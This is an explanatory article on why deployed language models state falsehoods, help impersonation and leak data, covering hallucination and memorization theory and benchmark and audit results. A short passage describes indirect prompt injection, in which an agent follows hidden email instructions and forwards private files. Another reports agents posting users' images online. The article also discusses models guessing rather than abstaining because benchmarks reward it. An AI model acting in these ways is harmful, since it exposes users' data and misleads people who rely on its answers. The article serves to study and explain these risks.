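# Misinformation, impersonation and data leakage from deployed language models: the evidence

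## How false statements, faked identities and leaked data arise in a deployed model

Misinformation, impersonation and data leakage are recurring risks of language models in public use. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to write. The same ability produces a sound summary of a contract, a wrong date in a biography, a convincing email that claims to be from somebody's bank manager and, occasionally, a stranger's real phone number. Statisticians, psychologists, fraud investigators and lawyers all study these outcomes, but they often use the same words for different measurements, so some of their disagreements are only about terminology.

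### From training text to a public assistant

A language model is first trained to predict the next word in a text. OpenAI's explainer for the general public, *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned". An untrained model's predictions are close to random. Training slightly adjusts the model's weights, the large set of numbers that determines its output, so that likely continuations get a higher probability. After training on a great deal of text, the model gives "right", "around" and "back" a high probability. It produces an answer one word (or piece of a word) at a time, each chosen with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers.

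The first stage of training, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with over 100 expert contributors. Pre-training produces a base model with broad knowledge of language. In the next stage, post-training, developers train the base model further on chosen examples and reward the outputs that people prefer. The text for both stages comes from the public internet, partner companies, users, hired trainers and researchers. A user's conversation can therefore become training material unless the user has opted out.

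The public uses an assistant, which is the model together with its instructions, filters, search tools and stored conversations. Bengio and colleagues, for example, call GPT-5 a model and ChatGPT a system that joins several models to a chat window, content filters, web access and other applications. In such a system, retrieval gives the model documents or search results to answer from, and tools let the model's output trigger actions. An assistant that uses tools to pursue a goal over several steps is an agent. In late October 2026, for example, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) announced a connection to Apple's iCloud that lets ChatGPT search a user's email and change calendar entries. A model can therefore handle private text that was not in its training data.

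### False statements

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) report a May 2025 test in which they asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three tries it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. Each answer was a hallucination, a plausible false statement that a model produces as if it were fact. Declining to answer, or replying "I don't know", would have been an abstention. Models hallucinate partly for statistical reasons and partly because of how developers grade them.

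Another common definition of hallucination covers any output that has no grounding in the training data or the prompt. Under this definition, a false claim that a model accurately repeats from a web page is not a hallucination, but a lucky guess at someone's birthday is, even though it is true. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), from the US government's standards institute, uses the term "confabulation" and includes answers that stray from the prompt or contradict the model's earlier statements. If a summary adds a correct fact that was missing from the original document, some tests therefore count it as an error and others do not, so two published hallucination rates may not measure the same thing.

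Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intention behind it. The American Psychological Association takes this view in a report cited in *The gateway (mis)belief model*, a study of climate beliefs, but NIST reserves the word for unintentional cases. There is little dispute that disinformation is false content spread to deceive. These categories are hard to apply in practice because a text rarely shows what its sender intended. For this reason, *Online COVID-19 Misinformation and Infodemic Governance During the Peak Pandemic Period*, a review of 100 studies, treats them as conceptual distinctions and does not use them to judge individual users.

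Suppose an assistant gives a voter the wrong closing time for a polling station. This error is a hallucination. When the voter passes it on to neighbours in good faith, it becomes misinformation. If a campaigner who knows the right time reposts the wrong one, the same statement becomes disinformation. Making models more accurate therefore addresses only part of the problem, because some people ask for false news stories deliberately, and a more capable model may write them better.

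### Real people and invented ones

Impersonation means pretending to be a particular real person or organisation. A fraudster might use a model to copy a manager's writing style, or use a voice clone, which is generated speech that imitates someone's voice. A synthetic identity is an invented person, often built from a mix of real and made-up details, used to open accounts, get hired or gain trust.

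US lenders long had several competing definitions of synthetic identity fraud, so the Federal Reserve convened 12 fraud experts to settle on one, which it released in April 2021. The Federal Reserve's *Synthetic Identity Fraud Defined* describes the fraud as combining pieces of personally identifiable information "to fabricate a person or entity" and committing a dishonest act for personal or financial gain. Names, birth dates and Social Security numbers are primary elements, because in combination they usually identify one individual. Addresses, phone numbers, email accounts and a digital footprint are supplemental elements, which make an identity more believable but cannot establish it alone. A language model is most obviously useful for the supplemental elements, since it can write years of plausible posts for a person who does not exist.

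People sometimes use faked identities for purposes other than theft. The Federal Reserve's list of uses includes taking out loans that the borrower never means to repay, but also what it calls "fraud for living", where someone who can't or won't use their own details applies for a job or a flat and intends to pay the bills.

Synthetic identity fraud is harder to count than impersonation. An impersonated woman can tell her bank that she never made the call, but when the borrower is invented, there is no such person to report the fraud, and the lender may record the loss as an ordinary bad debt. Adoption of the Federal Reserve's definition of synthetic identity fraud is also voluntary, so two lenders' figures may cover different things. The definition predates ChatGPT and does not mention AI, so a rise in synthetic identity fraud does not by itself show a rise in fraud with language models.

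### Five ways for data to get out

Sensitive data can be personal data (information that relates to an identifiable living person) or a company's secrets. It can leak from an assistant or the systems around it in five ways. The examples are invented.

1. The model's weights: asked for a doctor's contact details, a model reproduces her home number from an old staff list that appeared many times in its training text.
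2. The developer's training systems: an engineer copies users' photographs, set aside for training, to a server without a password.
3. Stored prompts and logs: a thief with a stolen password reads a man's year of conversations with an assistant about his divorce.
4. Retrieved documents: a company's assistant answers a trainee's question from a salary spreadsheet that the trainee has no right to open.
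5. Actions taken by agents: an agent with access to a mailbox follows instructions hidden in an incoming email and forwards the owner's tax return to the sender.

A model "reveals its training data" in the strict sense only when it leaks text it has memorized. Memorization means that the model's weights store a particular training passage, so that the model gives it unusually high probability. Recovering such a passage from the model's output is called extraction. OpenAI writes that its models "do not store or retain copies" of training data, while NIST notes that language models under attack have revealed sensitive information from their training data. The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because a model can reproduce an exact passage without keeping a copy of the document if its weights make that passage very probable.

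In the other four paths, the data is stored in ordinary files, databases or mailboxes. Leaks from the developer's training systems are the easiest of these to mistake for leaks from the model's weights. *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed 53 cases in which its agents had posted users' images online, and that the images came from people who had agreed to let the company train on their data. The images were training data in the ordinary sense, but the agents posted the images themselves, so nobody had to extract anything from a model's weights.

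The remedy for a leak depends on where the data was stored. A firm can delete a log or correct a permission, but it can't delete a passage from the model's weights the way it would delete a database record. The output often doesn't show where the data came from. A phone number in an answer might come from the weights, a web search or something the user typed last month, or the model might have hallucinated a number with the right number of digits.

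The longer a provider keeps its logs, the more a theft exposes. In *Position*, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) compared large providers' policies as of September 2025. Anthropic had just extended retention from 30 days to five years for consumers who did not opt out of training, and Google's default was 18 months. Citing the programmer Simon Willison, Mireshghallah and Li attribute the danger with agents to a combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and some means of sending information out. An attacker can then plant instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read, a technique known as indirect prompt injection. Agents also leak data without an attacker when they misjudge what is appropriate to share with whom.

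Mireshghallah and Li's five-part list overlaps with this one but also includes deducing a person's traits from innocuous material and collecting scattered public facts about someone. Both can do real damage even if no confidential data leaks.

Some researchers argue that work on privacy has focused on the wrong kinds of leak. They counted 1,322 privacy papers from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. Of these, 48.4% dealt with leakage of training data, 43.6% with direct leakage of chats (mostly through work on private or decentralised computing), and 2.0% with leaks through retrieval and agents. This is an advocate's count, and the number of papers on a leak doesn't measure how often it happens. Still, it is a fair warning that the most studied kind of leak may not be the most common. The survey *Agents That Know Too Much* (June 2026) found no benchmark that tests an agent across all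 its data sources under a single privacy policy.

### From an output to a harm

NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences are. For a false statement, the likelihood has several parts, and it helps to write them out:

expected loss = answers given × share that are false × people who meet each false answer × share of them who act on it × average loss per person

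If an assistant answers a million questions about parking fines and 2% of the answers are wrong, it gives 20,000 wrong answers. If each has one reader, and one reader in ten acts on the error at an average cost of $50, the total cost is $100,000. The harm from a voice clone can be estimated the same way, from the calls made, the calls answered, the listeners fooled and the money sent. The method applies more loosely to a leak, where the steps are the data that comes out, the people who see it, the people who misuse it and the damage done.

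The multiplication is only a first approximation, because the links affect one another. OWASP, a software security organisation, states in *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* that overreliance, the habit of trusting output without checking it, worsens the impact of errors. NIST adds that people may come to rely too much on these systems as the systems become more reliable. If so, halving the error rate would reduce the loss by less than half, because readers would catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

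Very few studies measure the whole chain, and theory concerns only its start. A proof can show that a base model must make errors of a certain kind, given stated assumptions about its training, whereas testing can't show that such errors are unavoidable. But we can't calculate from such a proof how often a particular assistant will make errors when it can search the web and sometimes declines to answer.

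Measuring an error rate requires a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions, or an audit, in which outsiders put prepared questions to a public assistant and grade the answers. Either rate applies only to the questions, date and grading rules used. If the auditors picked hard or contentious questions, as they have good reason to do, the rate does not show how often the assistant errs in ordinary use. Bengio and colleagues describe a wider "evaluation gap", in which results on tests before release do not reliably predict how a system performs in real use, in part because some models have already seen the test questions in training. When an extraction test succeeds, it proves that the passage was in the model's weights, but a failure does not prove that it was absent, because the attack may have been weak.

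Experiments with people test the later links. Researchers randomly assign readers to see a text or not, so a difference in belief afterwards is an effect of the text. But the researchers also ensure that everyone in the first group sees the text and probably pays attention to it, which a real propagandist cannot do. A text can therefore have a large effect in the laboratory and a tiny one in an election. Changing what people believe also does not necessarily change what they do, and *The gateway (mis)belief model* acknowledges that scholars still disagree about whether misinformation changes behaviour much at all.

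Incident records, such as fraud complaints and breach notices, cover cases in which somebody has lost something. They are the best proof that a harm is possible in practice and the best source on how it came about. They can't be used to work out how common the harm is, because nobody knows how many attempts failed, how many victims kept quiet, or how often victims who blame AI are right. Bengio and colleagues similarly say that cases of scams, blackmail and other criminal uses of generated content are well documented, but that systematic data on their prevalence and severity is scarce.

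Unlike researchers, a court can order a company to hand over documents, question witnesses under oath, and decide who is responsible for what an assistant told a customer. But its findings concern one dispute, between parties who had the money and motive to pursue it to a ruling, and many such disputes end in a settlement with no findings.

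## Theory: why models invent rare facts and memorize others

Einstein's birthday appears on many web pages, but most people's birthdays appear on one page, such as an obituary, or on none. Facts that appear only once are central to two lines of theory. One derives a minimum rate of hallucination from the number of such facts. The other shows that a learner sometimes has to memorize single examples to be accurate on rare cases. A model can leak what it has memorized. Both lines of theory consist of proofs about simplified learners.

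### A floor under the error rate

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, prove that a model will hallucinate even in nearly ideal conditions. In their setting, every training document is true, contains at most one fact and comes independently from the same unchanging source. The model generates statements without a prompt. The result applies to arbitrary facts, which no rule connects. For example, nobody can work out what a stranger had for lunch from what other people had. The result doesn't cover systematic facts, such as 572 < 120,523, which follow from a rule.

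The model must also be calibrated, which means that its probabilities match real frequencies. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance of rain. Similarly, statements to which a calibrated language model gives a probability of one in a million each make up, on average, a millionth of real text. Pre-training pushes models towards calibration. Kalai and colleagues show that if a model gives a group of statements too much probability overall, scaling that probability down improves its predictions, so successful training leaves little error of this kind.

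Suppose the training data includes 1,000 birthday notices, and 200 of them are for people whose birthdays appear in no other notice. The argument has four steps.

1. The singleton rate, which is the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by the number of notices, is 20%.
2. Remove one notice at random. Its birthday is absent from the other 999 only if it is one of the 200, so the chance of this is 20%. The next notice from the same source is about as likely to contain a new birthday. The probability that the next fact is absent from the training data is called the missing mass, and using the singleton rate to estimate it is the Good–Turing method, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953.
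3. If the model only ever repeated birthdays from its training data, it would give 100% of its probability to statements that make up about 80% of real notices. It would then be overconfident about them, and so not calibrated. A calibrated model must therefore give about 20% of its probability to birthdays outside its data.
4. The model can only guess those birthdays. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so almost all of the 20% goes to false statements.

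A calibrated base model should therefore get about 20% of birthdays wrong, and these errors concern people absent from the training data. The 200 singletons only indicate how many such people there are, so a model could repeat all 200 correctly and still hallucinate at this rate.

The full bound subtracts several terms. With at least 99% probability over the choice of training data,

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

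where n is the number of training documents and miscalibration runs from 0 to 1. The third term is tiny for elaborate facts, such as who ate what, where, when and why, because false combinations vastly outnumber true ones. For birthdays, however, it is 300/364, or 0.82, which is far more than the singleton rate, so this version of the bound gives no information about them.

Kalai and colleagues proved a version that does work for birthdays and also covers questions and "I don't know" answers. It replaces 300/364 with 2/364, but its last term, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples, is larger. If the singleton rate is 20% and calibration is perfect, this guarantees an error rate of at least about 8% with a million examples and about 18% with 100 million. The rule that 20% singletons mean 20% errors is therefore an approximation for very large data sets. The true floor can't be much higher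 than the singleton rate, because Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated model with roughly that error rate.

The minimum hallucination rate depends on the type of fact. Kalai and Vempala suggest that perhaps half of all posts about people's lunches are unique, in which case a calibrated model would invent about half of the lunches it described. Titles of research articles tend to recur in CVs, indexes and reference lists. Few appear only once in the training data, so the theory gives no statistical reason for a model to invent them. Invented citations, which are among the best-known hallucinations, must have some other cause.

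### Generating and judging

Kalai and colleagues reach their more general bound by comparing two tasks: producing a valid statement and judging whether a given statement is valid. Imagine a quiz in which half the items are valid statements from the training source and half are false statements picked at random. Any language model can take this quiz without further training. It answers "valid" whenever it gives the statement a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible false statements. They prove that

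error rate in generating ≥ 2 × error rate on the quiz − (valid statements ÷ false statements) − miscalibration

To see where the factor of two comes from, suppose the model wrongly accepts 10% of the false statements and wrongly rejects valid statements that make up 10% of real text. Each accepted false statement has a probability above 1/E, so together they make up at least 10% of what the model generates. A calibrated model also gives about 10% of its probability to statements below the cut-off. Nearly all of this goes to other false statements, because the valid ones are few and each has a very low probability. The model therefore generates falsehoods at least 20% of the time, minus the small corrections. On the quiz, the same mistakes produce an error rate of only 10%, because valid and false statements each make up half of the items.

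The comparison lets us use what statisticians already know about why classifiers fail. Birthdays are hard because there is no pattern to learn, but a model can also be bad at a task that has a pattern. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 instead of 1 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons through the word letter by letter, counts reliably. It isn't clear that more training text would have helped V3, and the singleton rate is irrelevant to this kind of error.

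### Why guessing pays

Hallucination is unavoidable only for base models that are calibrated. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program never hallucinates if it answers only from a database and a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". Such a program is also badly calibrated as a model of text. Post-training can make a model less calibrated too. In OpenAI's own tests with multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

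Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations survive post-training largely because of how models are graded. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention. Any guess with some chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining. For example, a guess with a 10% chance earns 0.1 points on average. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its scale may still rank "I don't know" below a fairly good answer that contains a hallucination.

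Their remedy is to penalise errors and to state the penalty in the question. Choose a threshold t, and give 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −t/(1−t) for an error. If the model's answer has probability c of being right, its expected score is

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero when c(1 − t) > (1 − c)t, which simplifies to c > t. Answering therefore pays only if confidence exceeds the threshold. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. An answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so the model should give it. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, and the model should abstain. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for 0.75 as 2.)

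Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the journal version of that paper, tested whether the rule would reward a more careful model. They gave 4,326 factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, frontier models that newer ones have since replaced. They tested each model with and without a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer seeking a high score would leave it out. Once the questions stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty. With no penalty, it picked the better of the two answers instead of abstaining. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have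 done better by never answering.

This is good evidence that the choice of scoring rule can decide whether a safeguard looks worthwhile. It isn't direct evidence that accuracy scores caused today's hallucinations, because that would require showing how developers chose between versions of their models. Accuracy scores do give developers an incentive to favor models that guess, but there are other incentives, such as users' impatience with an assistant that keeps declining to answer.

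Training a model to follow the rule is also harder than writing it down. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), Wu and colleagues stated thresholds in the prompt but reported that their method did not make the model behave differently at different thresholds. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids the instability of training on individual thresholds by averaging over them. The model states a confidence p with each answer, and its reward is the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong) minus the squared difference between p and the outcome. The model scores best by stating its true chance of being right, and software or a user can apply any threshold afterwards.

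### Why learning can require memorization

Singletons have a different role in the theory of memorization. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) set out to explain why the most accurate image classifiers fit even odd or mislabelled training examples. He measures label memorization by comparing two versions of a classifier, one trained with an example and one without it. If the example is a photo of a rare bird, and the first version labels it correctly 95% of the time and the second 10% of the time, the score is 0.85. Memorizing a label involves storing much less than memorizing a passage of text, but Feldman's argument for label memorization is the starting point for stronger results.

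Feldman assumes that data falls into many small groups, such as one species of bird photographed from one angle, and that a few groups are common while many are rare. Suppose a training set of n examples has only one from a certain group. The group might account for about 1/n of future cases, so that remembering the example's label noticeably improves accuracy, or it might be so rare that remembering the label is practically useless. It is impossible to tell which from one example, so a learner must memorize the useless labels along with the useful ones to get close to the best possible accuracy.

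A model that doesn't memorize can be much less accurate. Feldman gives a numerical example with 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 groups, where the second most common group is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are singletons, meaning the only example from their group. With ten equally common labels to choose from, the best possible learner has an error rate of about 15%, and one that fits singletons poorly has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher. Methods that limit memorization, such as differential privacy, therefore reduce accuracy, and Feldman argues that the loss can be greater for rare subgroups.

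*When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) extends the argument from labels to whole examples. One of its tasks is a simplified version of predicting the next word. Each group has its own long string of random bits. A training example names the group and gives its string up to a random point, with some bits flipped by chance. In the test, the learner gets another partial string from one of the groups and has to predict the next bit. A learner with only one example from that group can't know in advance which bit it will have to predict, so it has to store all the bits it saw.

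Brown and colleagues prove that, in tasks like this, any learner with near-optimal accuracy must store nearly all the information in a large share of its training examples. The learner can't distinguish the chance flips from the real pattern, so it must store them too, even though they are useless for prediction. By analogy, a model that needs an unusual letter to learn how such letters are written may also store the writer's Social Security number. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) likewise concludes that memorization is necessary in certain problems with long strings of bits when the learner has just one relevant example.

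These results depend on data being scarce. Brown and colleagues' main setting has about as many groups as examples. With enough additional data, the singletons disappear, and for some tasks a far smaller model is then enough. The proofs also assume that groups are independent, which Brown and colleagues call a significant simplification for natural language. They expect weaker versions of the results to hold without this assumption.

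Even where a model must contain an example, the theorems don't show that an attacker could extract it with a reasonable amount of computing. Brown and colleagues did recover over 97% of the bits in singletons, on average, just by querying small classifiers trained on synthetic data. Extraction tests are needed to find out whether this works on large language models.

### The link between hallucination and leakage

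Suppose a local newspaper prints each resident's birthday once, and half of its issues are in a model's training data. If questions about the same residents are likely to come up again, the model has to memorize the birthdays in those issues to be as accurate as possible, and an attacker might extract them. For residents in the other issues, a calibrated base model makes dates up. Data with many one-off facts thus creates a risk of leakage for people in the training data and a risk of invented facts about people outside it.

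The two arguments nevertheless rest on different assumptions. The hallucination bound requires calibration and holds however much the model has stored. The memorization results require near-optimal accuracy but not calibration. They also apply only when an example helps predict later cases, whereas Kalai and Vempala assume that one fact doesn't help predict another. A system can therefore have one problem without the other. A program that looks up answers in a database of birthdays and otherwise abstains never hallucinates, but it could leak every birthday it contains. A small model trained on the same records might store almost none of them and often invent dates.

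Remedies for invention and memorization can also conflict. Repeating rare facts in the training data reduces the number of singletons, but it may make personal facts easier to extract.

### How well the theory holds up

The 20% in the birthday example is not an estimate for ChatGPT or any other assistant, because the proof covers questions asked as often as the corresponding facts appear in the training text, and people don't choose their questions that way. Post-training, web search and abstention also change the rate. Even for a base model, estimating the rate would require counting how often each fact appears across a vast body of text, in all its different wordings. Researchers can still test whether hallucination changes with singletons and calibration as the theory implies.

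Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the bound by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They began with simple models that choose each item based only on the one before it, trained on 10,000 film records (actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year). As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose with the singleton rate. Because the bound subtracts miscalibration, a hallucination rate that rises more slowly than the singleton rate is consistent with the theory.

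Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four small language models on invented biographies and deliberately miscalibrated them by repeating some training examples. In T5-Small, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training reduced hallucination by roughly 40%. Accuracy stayed about the same as before the repetition, although it would have kept improving without it. The direction of the effect fits the theory, since an overconfident model that keeps to familiar facts invents fewer new ones.

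The 40% figure doesn't carry over to other models. In two versions of GPT-2, whose design is closer to that of today's assistants, late repetition increased hallucination, while early repetition reduced it by 8–10%. A model trained this way may also bring up the repeated facts too often. The experiments support the link between singletons, calibration and hallucination, but they don't yet provide a reliable way to reduce hallucination.

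In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) ask whether a model could avoid hallucination by giving up calibration. They define a model's innovation rate as the share of its output that is absent from the training data. Suppose at most one in 1,000 unseen statements is true and the model can't tell which. If 10% of its output is new, their theorem implies that, with 95% probability, at least 9.8% of its output is false. This result holds even if the model isn't calibrated, so within this framework a model can avoid hallucination only by never saying anything new. A larger training set doesn't weaken the result as long as the model keeps producing new statements at the same rate.

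Their experiment is less convincing than the proof. They trained simple models on 2,350 customer reviews and found that innovation closely tracked hallucination. But they counted an output as a hallucination if it didn't read like a review, which has little to do with whether it was true.

Models can often do better than chance on unseen statements, because many facts are neither fully arbitrary nor fully systematic. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) therefore drop the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. They add a "frontier" of plausible candidates, such as chemical formulas that resemble known materials. If each candidate has a one-in-five chance of being right, a model that proposes them would average one discovery for every four falsehoods. Under their assumptions, the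 singleton rate limits discoveries as well as hallucinations. When they trained models on materials science and genetics data with different singleton rates, more singletons consistently led to more correct predictions of results the models couldn't have seen. Removing one-off facts to make a model more truthful could therefore also reduce how many new results it predicts correctly.

The assumption about abstention matters most for assistants. The 2024 proof leaves abstention out, and the 2025 proof includes it but still concerns calibrated models, which say "I don't know" about as often as their training text does. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined the internal signals of ten post-trained models of modest size as they processed answerable and unanswerable questions. Just before each reply, they compared how strongly the model favoured words that begin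 an answer with how strongly it favoured words that begin an abstention. The difference separated answerable from unanswerable questions well above chance, yet the models still favoured answering 27% of the unanswerable ones on average. Adding a small classifier that used the models' internal signals raised the accuracy of the decision to answer or abstain by 12.2 percentage points. The signals thus contained usable information about which questions were unanswerable, but the models often favoured answering anyway. Training that rewards guessing would produce this pattern, although the study didn't test the cause.

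None of this explains why models make mistakes about facts that appear repeatedly in their training data, such as article titles. Kalai and Vempala suggested limited capacity as one possible reason, and two papers develop the idea. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, compare a model to a Bloom filter, a data structure that checks whether an item is on a list and saves space by accepting some items that aren't. They prove that when memory is limited and the facts have no pattern, the most efficient strategy is to give high confidence to some false statements, even with perfect data and training. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) separates errors about facts that were missing from the training data from errors about facts that were present but imperfectly stored. More data on a subject can supply missing facts, but it doesn't add capacity to a model that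 has none left.

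## Benchmarks and audits: how often assistants state falsehoods

Suppose an assistant answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 30 wrongly, and replies "I don't know" to the other 10. Its hallucination rate is 30% of all questions, 33% of the 90 it tried to answer, or 75% of the 40 it didn't answer correctly. A user who wants to know how often to expect a false answer needs the 30%. Someone deciding whether to trust an answer they already have needs the 33%. The 75% measures how often the model guesses when it doesn't know.

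Long answers add another choice, because a tester can count either the false claims or the answers that contain at least one.

### Tests of recall

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, measures factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. In *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), the hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that weren't correct, including partial answers and abstentions. A separate net score, from −100 to 100, is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. This amounts to the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed, with the threshold at 50%.

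Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, leads with a net score of 67 and 79% of questions answered correctly, so it got about 12% wrong. Leaving partial answers aside, that is about 13% of the questions it attempted. The benchmark reports a much higher hallucination rate, about 57%, because it counts the same wrong answers as a share of only the questions the model did not get fully right (12 out of 21 in every 100).

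Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. They must have answered at most 4% of all questions wrong, far fewer than Fable 5.2. But their net scores are lower than Fable's, so they must also have given fewer right answers. LFM3-1.7B, a model small enough to run on a phone, has the next lowest rate, 8%. A model can get a low rate without knowing much, since one that always abstained would score 0%.

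Artificial Analysis removed the easiest questions from *AA-Omniscience* in October 2026, which lowered most models' scores. On the previous version, GPT-6 Astra led with a net score of 44. Fable 5.1 scored 43 and answered 67% of questions correctly, which implies that it answered 24% wrongly. Fable 5.2 halved that share on the harder set of questions. Models might have seen the published questions in training, but 86 models scored almost the same on public and private questions when the new version came out. That check predates Fable 5.2.

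Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on closed-book questions, which a model must answer from memory. The newer model gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower, though a ranking by accuracy alone would put it ahead.

Abstaining also helped an earlier Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, on a deliberately hard test in 12 languages. The questions came from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's results, reports that the model had the lowest rate of wrong answers, 12.1%, because it tended to reply that it was unsure.

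Developers' own figures are harder to interpret when they come without details of the test. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the post in which OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra. Within about a day, the model's reported hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back, and the rate for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI said that most evaluations have noise "within a few percentage points". Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford objected that the system card, the technical report that accompanies a model, doesn't give the number of test items.

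The precision of Astra's 4.2% depends on the number of test items. With 500 items, sampling error alone means the true rate could be about 2.4% to 6%. With 10,000, it could be about 3.8% to 4.6%. Astra's improvement on Sol is too large for sampling error to explain in either case, provided both models got the same questions. But it makes little sense to compare Astra's 4.2% with either the 12% or the 57% for Fable 5.2.

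### Answers with web search

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, it published error rates for answers to real users' prompts with web search switched on. *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports that 12.9% of the older GPT-4o's claims were incorrect and that 20.6% of its responses contained at least one major incorrect claim. For GPT-5's reasoning version, the figures were 4.5% and 4.8%.

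GPT-4o made an average of 6.8 correct claims per response, so it made nearly eight claims in total. If its errors had been spread randomly, about two-thirds of responses would have contained at least one error. Since only a fifth contained a major error, many of the errors must have been minor or concentrated in the same responses. These models are now out of date, but the same arithmetic applies to any assistant that writes long answers.

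A claim can also be true even if the page cited for it doesn't support it. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) mentions a Washington University in St. Louis study of Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results. The study found that about one in nine claims had no support in the cited sources. A small fraction of these unsupported claims involved fabrication, and the rest lacked citations. Google replied that Overviews sometimes combine several pages.

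### The broadcasters' audit

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) produced with the BBC, is one of the largest audits of news answers. In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries collected over 3,000 answers in 14 languages from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They all used the same 30 core questions, chosen from questions audiences had asked, such as "Is Türkiye in the EU?", and could add local ones. The main results come from 2,709 answers to the core questions.

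Journalists from the broadcasters graded each answer on accuracy, sourcing, whether it separated opinion from fact, whether it added a viewpoint missing from the source, and whether it gave enough context. For each criterion they could choose no issues, some issues, significant issues or "don't know". They found a significant issue on at least one criterion in 45% of answers, and an issue of some kind in 81%. Sourcing had significant issues in 31% of answers, accuracy in 20% and context in 14%. These three figures add up to more than 45% because many answers had significant issues on more than one criterion.

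The 20% is the closest of these figures to a rate of false statements. Much of it came from outdated information. In May 2025, answers from ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April. Copilot's answer also gave the date of his death. Copilot's answer about bird flu mentioned a vaccine trial "underway in Oxford", based on a BBC article from 2006.

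The accuracy figure also includes misquotation. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotes, 12% had significant problems with those quotes. Perplexity's answer about a refuse collectors' strike in Birmingham contained one altered quote and two that the BBC couldn't find anywhere.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
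| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Gemini's 76% was higher than the other assistants' rates because of its sourcing. Its accuracy was similar, as all four assistants had significant accuracy problems in 18–22% of answers. Graders marked Gemini down for missing sources, citations that didn't support the claim and references that nobody could check. Asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, it attributed its answer to a satirical Radio France segment but linked to a video from *The Telegraph* that contained none of the information. Without Gemini, the average would have been about 34% instead of 45%.

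The headline figure also depended on the mix of questions. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

Two things may have raised the sourcing figure. The broadcasters told the assistants to use the broadcasters' own sources where possible, which most users wouldn't do, so the assistants had more chances to misrepresent those sources. The graders' employers also have a stake in how assistants credit them, and the report calls for giving them more control over the use of their content. Neither point casts much doubt on the plain factual errors.

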